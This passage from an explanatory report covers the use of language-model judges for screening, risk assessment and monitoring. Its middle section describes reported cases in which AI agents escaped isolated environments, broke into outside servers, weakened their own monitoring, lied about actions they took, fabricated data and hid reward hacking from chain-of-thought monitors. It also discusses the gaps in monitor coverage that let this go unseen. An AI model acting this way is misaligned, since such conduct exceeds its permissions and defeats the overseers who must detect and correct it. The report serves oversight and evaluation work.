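Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, earlier gave a similar guarantee for judges that choose the better of two answers. Their system starts with a cheap judge and moves to a stronger one only if the cheap judge's confidence is low. To measure a judge's confidence, they prompted it repeatedly with different examples of people's preferences and checked how far its verdicts agreed. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the system gave verdicts on 63%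 of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, using GPT-4 for 17.5% of its evaluations. It tended to abstain when people also disagreed about the answer.

A judge can meet a limit on its overall error rate and still miss every rare failure. If 1% of conversations contain a wrong refund rule, a judge that never flags anything is wrong about only that 1% and would meet a 5% limit. The company would therefore have to set a separate limit on failures among the conversations that the judge clears. Disclosures occur in only 0.02% of all conversations before screening. To show that fewer than 0.01% of cleared conversations contain one, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 of them without finding any, by the rule of three.

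### When the guarantee lapses

The calculation assumes that the labelled cases and the future ones are random draws from the same traffic. Suppose 90% of the accepted verdicts concern clothing, with an error rate of 4%, and 10% concern furniture, with an error rate of 30%. The overall error rate is 6.6%, below a 10% limit. If furniture grows to 40% of accepted verdicts, the overall rate rises to 14.4%, even though the judge's confidence and the threshold have not changed.

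Badshah and colleagues state that a judge must be recalibrated after any change to the task, the judge or the model it assesses, but milder changes may do no harm. When they repeated their web searches about three months later, fewer than half of the results overlapped, yet average error rates stayed below the limits. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some models and tested on answers from others, and still met their target in more than 90% of runs. In both tests the questions came from the same source as before, so neither shows what happens when the questions change, as they would if a shop started selling furniture. The shop could recalibrate with fresh labels from its random audits, and send more cases to people until it has enough labels.

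### Blocking a reply or reviewing it later

Staged screening can run before the customer sees a reply or after the conversation has ended.

| | Blocking before delivery | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every customer waits for at least the first judge | None |
| Cost | One judgement per reply, at full price | One per conversation, at half price in batches |
| Effect of a false alarm | A customer loses a good answer or waits for a person | A reviewer loses three minutes |
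| Effect of catching a disclosure | The data stay private | The company can warn the affected customer and repair the fault |

False alarms multiply when the judge checks each reply instead of each conversation. If the 100,000 conversations contain 600,000 replies, a judge with a specificity of 99% per reply would wrongly flag about 6,000. A second judge that upheld 5% of these flags would still withhold 300 good replies a day. But if the first judge takes one second and the second takes ten, about 99% of replies would arrive only one second late.

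Blocking is most useful for irreversible harm, such as a disclosure or a payment to the wrong account. A customer who was told the wrong return period for her coat is no worse off if the company corrects the error the next morning, while she can still return the coat.

One way to avoid the delay is to run the check alongside the assistant. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that Grow Therapy, a US mental-health company, offers clients between therapy sessions. While one model writes the coach's reply, a second checks the client's messages for signs of danger. If it finds a serious concern, the software pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Because the second model works from the client's messages, it can't be relied on to stop a harmful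 reply to a harmless message. A separate model scores every conversation afterwards.

A blocking judge also has to be connected to the software that does the blocking. *Catching One in Five* describes a food-ordering agent whose judge noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 generated test conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The judge's scoring form had no category for such faults, and the judge put nearly all of them under "brand voice". None of the notes stopped a conversation from passing, because the software that decided this did not use the judge's scores. It used only a check for missing replies and a few fixed rules.

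### Severity levels and reviewers' time

The company can decide in advance what each kind of flag triggers. An illustrative scheme:

| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A reply contains another customer's address | Software holds the reply, and a reviewer reads it within 15 minutes |
| High | The assistant is about to pay a refund to a new account | Software holds the payment until a person approves it |
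| Medium | Wrong return period | A reviewer reads it within a working day, and the company corrects the advice |
| Low | Unclear or curt reply | The company tracks the rate, and reviewers read a sample |

*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) sends cases to human reviewers when they are severe, when the judge is uncertain, or when the system's answers diverge between languages.

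The number of alerts has to stay within what reviewers can read. A reviewer who reads for six hours a day can handle 120 conversations, enough for the 66 flags in the first illustration. If the first judge's specificity fell from 99% to 97%, there would be 166 flags a day. After ten days the backlog would be 460 conversations, and a disclosure at the back of the queue would wait nearly four days to be read. More reviewers would help, but Rao and colleagues list hiring suitable staff among the difficulties of monitoring.

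Slingshot AI ran into this limit in September 2025. Its researchers had a judge read each of 10,000 Ash conversations four times, and sent a conversation to clinicians if any run flagged it and the live screening system had not. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the researchers required at least three of the four runs to flag a conversation. The September data suggest that the stricter rule misses few real failures. Among 318 conversations with only one or two flags, clinicians confirmed no case in which a user at risk had received no crisis resources.

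Too many false alarms also make reviewers less accurate. Scult and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay alert for rare events for more than 30 minutes. At a precision of 1.8%, a reviewer reads about 55 false alarms for each real disclosure and may well skim past the real one. At 24%, the reviewer reads about three false alarms for each real disclosure.

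The company should therefore check its reviewers too, for instance by adding known failures to their queue. In the study of medical answers above, one physician labelled 6% of one set of responses unsafe, then 88% of another, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 responses. The researchers excluded the physician's labels for the second set.

### Reviewers who defer to the judge

A judge's explanation can sway the people who review its flags, just as it can sway those who label a validation set. In an example from Badshah and colleagues, a judge approved the answer that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called this "a well-documented fact". Once it had search results, the judge correctly concluded that the actor was Johnny Depp.

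The transcript can mislead a reviewer as well. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents in a simulated bank, and some of them took an action that changed a customer's account, then told the customer they had not taken it. A reviewer who read only the messages would have recorded a correct refusal. Reviewers need to see the record of what the agent did before they read the judge's account of it.

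In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which assessed chatbots' conversations with adolescents about mental health, clinicians first recorded which criteria applied and how the chatbot had handled them. They then saw the automated result and stated whether they agreed. The company's reviewers could follow the same order, but they would still know that the judge had flagged every conversation in the queue. The company could mix in unflagged conversations from the random audit it needs anyway, so that reviewers couldn't assume a conversation had been flagged.

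Hiding the judge's explanation slows the reviewer, who has to find the problem in a long conversation alone. The extra time seems worthwhile for critical cases and for any labels the company uses to measure the judge. For an ordinary refund error, showing the two quotations the judge compared is probably a reasonable shortcut.

### Returning confirmed failures to the test set

When a reviewer confirms a failure, engineers can remove personal details from the conversation and add it, along with some reworded variants, to the tests they run before each release. The repaired system should then pass the original case and the variants. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* closes a case only after the failure has not recurred in several consecutive rounds of testing and the repair has caused no related failures.

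Passing one round of tests is weak evidence because a language model can respond differently each time. If the assistant still gave the wrong return period in 20% of attempts, it would pass three tests in a row about half the time. It would take 14 tests to bring the chance of passing them all below 5%.

False alarms can also show where a system needs adjusting. Reviewers at Grow Therapy noticed that the safety system was sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues say that later checks found fewer interruptions and no drop in real cases caught, but they give no figures. Reviewers also found that the coach increasingly took the client's side in conflicts with other people. The company traced part of this to how much of the earlier conversation the coach could draw on, and reduced it.

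### What deployed systems have reported

No published account from health, banking or customer service appears to give total traffic, flags and confirmed failures for the same live system. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) notes that most evidence on medical judges comes from archived cases and benchmarks instead of trials in daily care. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that a bank deployed to sort reports of fraud, scams and disputes. Its developers tested it on synthetic customers because they had no labelled chats.

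Scult and colleagues, three of whom work for Grow Therapy, report traffic of 352,649 conversations over about ten months. They also report that clinicians confirmed lower quality about four times as often in conversations flagged for it as in unflagged ones. But they don't give the number of flags or of confirmed failures, so the rates could be 80% and 20%, or 4% and 1%.

The Ash audit comes closest, although it covers a sample of conversations from users who had agreed to share data, and the company's own researchers led it. The judge screened for suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

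| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags needed, out of four runs | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by live screening | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

With the stricter rule, clinicians confirmed a risk in 51% of referred conversations, up from 16%. Live screening had missed all 80 confirmed cases, though the chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of them. Live screening found at most 85% of the risk cases among the conversations the judge flagged, a figure that assumes it was right about all 456 it caught.

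Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. Many of those 800 were false alarms, so this rate doesn't measure how often a user at risk went without help. Among the 80 confirmed cases, the rate is 3.8%. It falls to about 0.6% if the 456 conversations that live screening caught are also counted as real cases.

Clinicians also read 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts and found six with signs of risk. The judge had flagged all six and five others, and the chatbot had given crisis resources every time. With only six cases, the judge's sensitivity could be from 54% to 100%. By the rule of three, as many as 0.5% of conversations could involve a user at risk who received no crisis resources. That would be 100 of the 20,000 sampled, compared with the three that the audit found.

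## How AI developers monitor their own models

AI developers also use judges to monitor the agents their own staff work with. These agents write code, run experiments and take part in tests, often with broad access to the company's computers. The judges look for misalignment, behaviour that departs from what the developer wants, such as deceiving a user, acting without permission or manipulating a test. OpenAI described its monitoring in March 2026 and again in October, after some of its agents broke into another company's servers in July.

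### The judge of March 2026

In March, OpenAI said that a judge built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, monitored 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic. The judge read each session after it ended, including the tool calls and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Staff then reviewed the suspicious cases.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the judge read tens of millions of traces over five months. The judge raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour. The judge also flagged every case that employees had independently reported.

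If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the judge raised an alert on at most one trace in 20,000. This rate doesn't measure how often the agents misbehaved, because some alerts came from red-teaming rather than ordinary work, some of the others may be false, and the count excludes any misbehavior the judge missed.

The match with employee reports is weak evidence about those misses, because employees can report only what they notice. An employee who sees only the finished code may never learn that the agent falsely claimed to have tested it. Suppose the agents misbehaved 400 times and employees reported the 20 most obvious cases. A judge that caught those 20 and 180 others would match every report and still miss half of the misbehaviour. OpenAI would have learned more from the comparison if the judge had failed it, since a judge that misses what employees noticed is clearly not good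 enough.

The absence of alerts at the highest level could also mean either that no agent did anything that severe or that one did and the judge missed it. OpenAI could tell which only by testing the judge on severe cases already known from another source.

### The gap in coverage in July 2026

Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July, agents running on an unreleased research model got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials there. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

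OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors in those evaluations, so no judge read the traces. The incident is therefore evidence of a coverage failure, not of how accurate the judge is. The 99.9% figure from March referred to coding agents and did not include these evaluations.

A judge can catch failures only in the traffic it reads:

share of all failures caught = share of failures that occur in monitored traffic × sensitivity

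Suppose a judge catches 90% of the failures it reads and covers practically all coding traffic, but half of all serious failures happen in evaluations it doesn't cover. It would catch only 45% of all serious failures. Those evaluations may also be the most dangerous part, because an agent assigned to break into computers is more likely to break into the wrong one than an agent fixing a web page.

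Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's monitoring at about this time. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they estimated that only about 75 to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring. A judge probably read less than that. Diario TI reports that between May and July, about 10% of the traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor from Codex, its coding agent, may have gone unread.

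In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the expanded monitoring requires about 20% more computing during development.

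### The system of October 2026, layer by layer

On 29 October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system with four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, and a human response. Like the staged screening discussed earlier, the system uses few resources for its first checks and more for the cases that remain.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. As a language model processes text, it computes numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read and written so far. A probe is a small classifier that looks for activation patterns that tend to accompany deception, for instance. Probes take little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Unlike a judge, a probe doesn't read the text or follow written criteria, and it can't explain why it flagged something. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From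 Taking Unauthorised* says OpenAI has tuned its probes to catch as many cases as possible, even though this causes some false alarms.

The system also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still working out whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The random sample is much better for finding widespread failures than isolated ones. If the probes miss a single bad trace, the sample has a 5% chance of including it, but if they miss the same kind of failure in 100 traces, the chance of including at least one is over 99%. However, the next layer is itself a model, so a failure that both it and the probes miss would stay hidden unless a person also read some of the sample.

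Internal Codex traffic and reinforcement-learning runs on OpenAI's most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to layer 1. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes miss too much in this traffic or flag too much. A judge therefore reads this work without relying on the probes or the 5% sample to select it.

Layer 1 is a language-model judge that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For the two kinds of work that skip the probes, the judge runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). A turn can last for hours, and an agent can do a lot of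 damage in that time. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

Layer 2 is an agent that investigates what the judge flagged. It can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read the available transcripts from the monitored agent's earlier context windows, reconstruct the order of events, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. The evaluation's purpose often determines whether the flagged behavior is a problem. For example, a cybersecurity evaluation may have asked the agent to break into a server, and a judge that sees only the recent conversation may not be able to tell.

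OpenAI uses two investigators. The security investigator looks for cases in which someone should intervene, such as an agent that has escaped its isolated environment. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. Separating the two seems sensible, because a single threshold would either send urgent alerts about behaviour that needs no intervention or discard much of what researchers want to see.

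Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs. It compares the transcript with records from outside the conversation, such as network logs, system measurements and information about past incidents. This can expose a false account by the agent, such as a claim that it stayed offline when the network log contains a connection to an outside server. For work that layer 3 doesn't cover, the security investigator in layer 2 can alert people directly.

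Tests with web searches by Badshah and colleagues suggested that rereading the same evidence may add little. Layers 2 and 3 have an advantage over a second opinion because each adds evidence that the previous layer did not have.

### Who answers the alert

Where OpenAI has switched on paging, a high-priority alert typically reaches its security and training teams within 15 minutes. The responders review the evidence, examine the affected systems and contain the incident. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically.

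Diario TI reports that OpenAI doesn't page people around the clock about all its traffic because there are too many false alarms. Only alerts about the training of its most advanced models can page a responder at any hour. Other alerts page people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

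OpenAI doesn't report what share of the system's alerts turn out to be real, but these restrictions are indirect evidence that it isn't nearly all of them. If it were, OpenAI would have little reason to avoid waking its staff.

### A replay and a live detection

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment. In the real incident, the breach of Hugging Face's systems came more than 30 hours after that point.

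The replay suggests that the traces contained enough evidence for an early alert. It is much weaker evidence that the system would catch the next incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened and may have used that knowledge when it improved the monitors. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it in time. The incident began in an evaluation, and under the October rules, alerts from evaluations page staff only during working hours. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is about twice the 30 hours of warning in the replay. An automatic pause would avoid this delay, but only some kinds of alert trigger one.

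The September case is better evidence because nobody knew about it in advance. During a live training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

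The whole chain, from judge to human response, worked at least once under real conditions, but this was in advanced training, the only kind of work with round-the-clock paging. One success also doesn't show what share of escapes the monitors catch. If they had missed nine similar escapes that month, OpenAI might not know about them.

### What "monitored" covers

OpenAI has described its monitoring coverage several times, with figures that refer to different traffic. The latest description is in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026.

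| Date | Traffic | Share monitored | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Internal coding agents | 99.9% | OpenAI |
| Up to 21 July | Internal agents on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 | 75 to 94% eligible | METR and Redwood Research |
| October | Reinforcement-learning runs, evaluations and environments with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | All | OpenAI |
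| October | Workloads of models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking | Most | OpenAI |
| October | Internal Codex | All | OpenAI |
| November | Internal deployments of frontier models that use tools | All | OpenAI |
| November | Internal and external deployments of frontier models together | Most | OpenAI |

The 99.9% figure and the outside estimate are compatible, since a company can monitor nearly all of its coding agents but a smaller share of its agents overall. By November, OpenAI claimed to monitor all work of the kind in which the July incident began. The word "most" is less informative because it could mean 51% or 99%, and the rest could include the riskiest deployments or only trivial ones.

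A company can also lose coverage after setting it up. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports two cases in October in which OpenAI's own agents weakened the company's monitoring while working on internal coding tasks. A developer therefore needs a way to measure coverage that doesn't depend on the agents, such as regularly comparing the number of sessions its servers ran with the number its judge read.

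OpenAI no longer considers either isolation or monitoring enough on its own. According to the November post, the company relies most on these measures during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on limits built into the product.

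### Detection rates and disclosed cases

OpenAI evaluates its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, and audits current internal traffic. But Diario TI notes that the October post gives no numerical detection rates. Readers can't tell what share of misbehaviour the monitors catch, or how many alerts are false.

The post compares judges built on three versions of GPT-5.6. Those built on Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on Terra or Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that this is partly because its engineers had optimised the judge's instruction for Sol. For a fair comparison, they would have to tune an instruction for each model and test all three on cases they had not used for tuning. Sol also favoured its own answers more than any other model did in the ranking study by Ansari and colleagues. Ranking medical answers is a very different task,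 but OpenAI would do well to check whether Sol is more lenient with agents that run on Sol.

OpenAI has made some of its findings public as individual cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an agent that couldn't retrieve the earnings figures a user wanted, made some up, and presented them as data from the requested source. In another case, OpenAI found 27 instances of an unreleased model altering the summaries it used to continue its own work. OpenAI warns that these reports don't reflect how often misalignment occurs.

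Developers' reports of their own models' failures do not show which developer has the safer models. A developer that reads more of its traffic will find more failures to disclose, even if its models are no less safe. eWeek notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models accessed real organisations during evaluations. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic or Google DeepMind would require knowing how much of its traffic each company reads, its judge's error rates and the number of confirmed failures in similar work.

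OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December, lists further reasons for caution. Monitors may miss misbehaviour, and rare failures may take long observation to detect. Users and tasks change, which makes models harder to compare. When a safeguard blocks an action, researchers cannot see what the model would have done next. Internal traffic reflects the habits of OpenAI's researchers, so a failure that is rare in their use may be common elsewhere.

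Tests under artificial conditions avoid some of these problems, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable test cases, although the researchers had expected them to behave better in tests. Such a test could therefore overstate the failure rate in live use. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in live use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

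OpenAI uses auditor agents to search for conditions that provoke failures too rare or too dangerous to wait for. An auditor changes the task or the environment, observes how the model responds and adapts its next attempt. OpenAI has used this method to find models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. These cases can also be used to test what share of known failures a judge catches, although provoked failures may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

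### Keeping flags out of the reward

A developer that finds misbehaviour during training can lower the model's reward whenever the judge flags it. The model can then avoid the penalty either by no longer misbehaving or by continuing to misbehave without writing about it in its chain of thought. OpenAI has observed the second outcome in agents that continued to exploit flaws in their tasks while hiding this in their reasoning.

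The danger is that the monitoring data would look like progress. Suppose a model misbehaves 1,000 times and the judge catches 900 of these cases, mostly from the model's written reasoning. After training with penalties, it misbehaves 500 times but hides its intentions, and the judge catches 100. The number of flags has fallen by 89%, the misbehaviour by only half, and the judge's sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 20%. (These numbers are invented.)

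When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the training data. The monitors run asynchronously, so training doesn't have to wait for an investigation to finish. If an agent earned a high reward by cheating, training may still reinforce the cheating until engineers repair the task that allowed it. OpenAI apparently prefers this risk to teaching a model to hide its cheating, which would leave the judge with little evidence of it.

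Even without such penalties, the chain of thought may become less informative. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. During training and before release, OpenAI measures what it calls monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If monitorability falls from one model to the next, a judge's error rates measured on the older model no longer apply to the newer one.

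### Customers' agents

A version of the system also monitors customers' use of tools with OpenAI models that exceed the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It differs from the internal system mainly in that OpenAI doesn't routinely send flags to its own staff for review. Where the product supports it, the software pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

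OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a monitor meant to check whether an agent has properly interpreted the user's instructions when the consequences matter, such as when it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The documentation warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and that a flag doesn't establish wrongdoing. Because the check is asynchronous, an agent may delete files before the monitor stops it. Customers who need to prevent a particular action still have to block it in their own software.

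Diario TI reports that the monitor covers requests with tools through OpenAI's Responses interface but not through its Chat Completions interface. OpenAI also honors agreements to retain none of a customer's data, which can leave the judge with less context. This protects privacy but probably makes the judge's errors harder to measure. Responders can establish whether an alert about internal use was real, but OpenAI may never learn whether an outside user whose conversation it paused was actually in danger.

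OpenAI has also used automatic labelling on customer traffic to predict how a new model will behave. Before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March, OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and removed identifying details. It had the new model write its own final reply to each and labelled the replies automatically. This method estimates how the new model will behave on realistic requests without exposing any customer to it. OpenAI cautions that traffic and its own evaluation software change over time, and that the original conditions are difficult to reconstruct faithfully.

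Reconstruction is even harder for agents because a new model may call a tool that the old one never used. OpenAI uses a separate language model to simulate the tool's response, based on a snapshot of the files and the recorded calls. An implausible response could reveal to the agent that the situation is artificial.

Anthropic's Clio, described earlier, also draws on customer conversations but gives no failure rate to compare with OpenAI's estimates.

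### What outsiders have checked

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they had an OpenAI escort and worked on devices that never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and published a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

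They found several flaws that could, in principle, have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions, but this doesn't show that any agent had used them. METR originally announced that OpenAI had repaired all of the flaws, then corrected this on 29 October. OpenAI now says that it has repaired most and is still working on one. Neither group has verified the repairs.

The outside review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, before OpenAI expanded it. The review supports the view that coverage before the incident was incomplete. It doesn't test the probes, investigators or paging described in October, and it doesn't estimate how often the judge is wrong about the traces it reads.

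On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with the access of an employee.

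Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions.
2. Demanding tests and red-teaming do not provoke such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because if a model could plan subversion without its reasoning showing it, the lack of flags in internal traffic would be poor evidence that no model had tried.

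monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, set out Apollo's wider proposal for what evaluators should test. Their first claim is coverage: monitors run in every internal setting. The second is capability: the monitors would detect agents operating inside the company without authorisation. The third is that the monitors themselves are trusted. This last claim matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and a judge might share the agent's faults or even cooperate with it. One partial test would be to compare the judge's miss rate on agents that run on its own model with its miss rate on unrelated agents, as Pombal and colleagues did for written answers.

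Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

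## Using judge results in risk assessment and regulation

The assistant gives wrong refund advice in 1.15% of conversations. To assess the risk, the company has to combine that rate with the number of people exposed, the harm a failure can do and the chance of correcting it in time. A manager can't tell from the rate alone how many customers lose money, how much they lose or whether anyone needs to act.

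### From a failure rate to an expected loss

A simple version of the calculation is

expected loss = conversations × failure rate × share not corrected in time × chance of harm × average loss

For example, the weighted estimate of the failure rate from the 500 human labels and 20,000 judge verdicts is 1.15%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 2.4%. If all of these failures are wrong refund advice and each affects a different customer, then at 100,000 conversations a day, about 1,150 customers a day would receive wrong advice.

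Suppose a first judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity reads every conversation, and a second judge keeps 90% of its correct flags and 5% of its false alarms. Together they catch 81% of the failures and leave about 1,080 flags a day, which nine reviewers can read in six hours each. If three-quarters of the customers the company contacts see the correction in time, it corrects 0.81 × 0.75, or about 61%, of the wrong answers. About 450 customers a day still believe the wrong date. If one in five of them acts on it and loses an average of $60 on a late return, their losses total about $5,400 a day.

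If the failure rate were at the upper limit of 2.4% instead of 1.15%, customers would lose about $19,800 a day. The judges would leave about 2,090 flags a day, nearly twice as many as nine reviewers can read, so the company would correct only about 31% of the wrong answers in time. Changing only the failure rate in the calculation would give a loss of about $11,300, which is too low because it assumes the company still corrects the same share of wrong answers. The company therefore has to recalculate that share for each failure rate it considers.

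The interval covers only the uncertainty in the failure rate. The one-in-five chance of harm is an assumption, and if the true figure were two in five, both losses would double. The company could estimate this chance by following up 200 affected customers, which would measure a 20% share to within about 5.5 percentage points either way. Multiplying the worst plausible values of all the factors together would give a loss much less likely than any one of those values. A simulation that repeatedly draws each factor from its plausible range would give a more realistic upper limit.

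### One line of a risk register

A risk register lists an organisation's risks, with a person responsible for each. The illustrative line for wrong refund advice could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant states a return period that contradicts the refund policy |
| Exposure | 100,000 conversations a day, of which about 1,150 contain wrong advice |
| Failure rate | 1.15%, with an upper limit of 2.4% |
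| Severity | Moderate: an average of $60 for customers who act on the advice, which the company can repay |
| Corrected in time | About 61%, or 31% at the upper limit |
| Expected loss | $5,400 a day, or $19,800 at the upper limit |
| Main uncertainty | How many customers act on wrong advice |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Threshold for action | The upper limit of the failure rate exceeds 2.5% |
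| Action | Within one working day, the assistant stops stating return periods and links to the policy instead. The owner then finds and compensates the affected customers. |

The owner needs the authority to restrict the assistant. An engineer who can only report the problem would be a poor choice.

Because the threshold applies to the upper limit, either bad performance or imprecise measurement can trigger it. The company's upper limit is already close, at 2.4%. Reviewers could label another 1,500 random conversations in 75 hours, and if the estimate stayed at 1.15%, the upper limit would fall to about 1.7%. A threshold on the estimate alone would give the company less reason to label more conversations.

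Compensating customers requires identifying them as well as counting them. The two judges miss about 220 affected customers a day, or 6,600 in a month. To find them, engineers could search every stored trace for a stated return period and compare it with the customer's order. Banks face a similar task. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes a US supervisory framework that covers false statements by AI systems about fees, rates, account status or policies. The framework suggests that after such an error a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independently verify that the remediation is complete.

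### Average scores and severe failures

An average quality score can't replace this line, because improvements elsewhere can hide a rise in wrong advice. Suppose a judge gives conversations with wrong refund advice an average of 3 out of 10 and all others 8.8. If 1% of conversations contain wrong refund advice, the overall average is 8.74. If that share doubles to 2% while a friendlier tone raises the other scores to 8.9, the overall average still rises to 8.78.

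Severe failures should also be reported separately. Adding the 20 daily data disclosures to the 1,150 refund errors raises the failure rate only from 1.15% to 1.17%. But if each disclosure causes $5,000 of harm on average, the disclosures cost $100,000 a day, more than 18 times the expected loss from refund advice.

The two risks also call for different responses, because the company can repay a refund but can't make a customer's address private again. The line for disclosures might name the head of data protection as owner and set the threshold at one confirmed case, with an immediate hold on replies that contain addresses. Its upper limit would have to come from a separate audit or a check designed for disclosures, since the refund judge does not check for them.

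### The judge as a model

If the refund judge becomes more lenient, the risk recorded in the risk register falls even though customers keep losing money. Banks call this kind of problem model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, which may result from decisions based on their output. The guidance does not formally cover language-model judges, but most of the controls it describes would suit them.

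Under the guidance, the strictness of controls depends on materiality, which combines a model's purpose with how much the business relies on its output. A judge that helps engineers choose traces to read could be wrong half the time without doing much damage. The same judge would need much stricter controls if its verdicts determined whether a payment went out.

An illustrative record for the refund judge might contain:

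| Control | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inventory | The judge's model, instruction and version, the software that reads its replies, its owner, and every report or alert that uses its verdicts |
| Stated purpose | Flag wrong return periods in English conversations, for the monthly failure rate and the review queue |
| Independent validation | People who did not build or tune the judge measure its errors on held-out conversations before its first use |
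| Change control | Engineers test any new model, instruction or policy document on the fixed labelled set, and run the old and new judges together before switching |
| Limits of use | Not for data disclosures, other languages, blocking replies or assessing employees |
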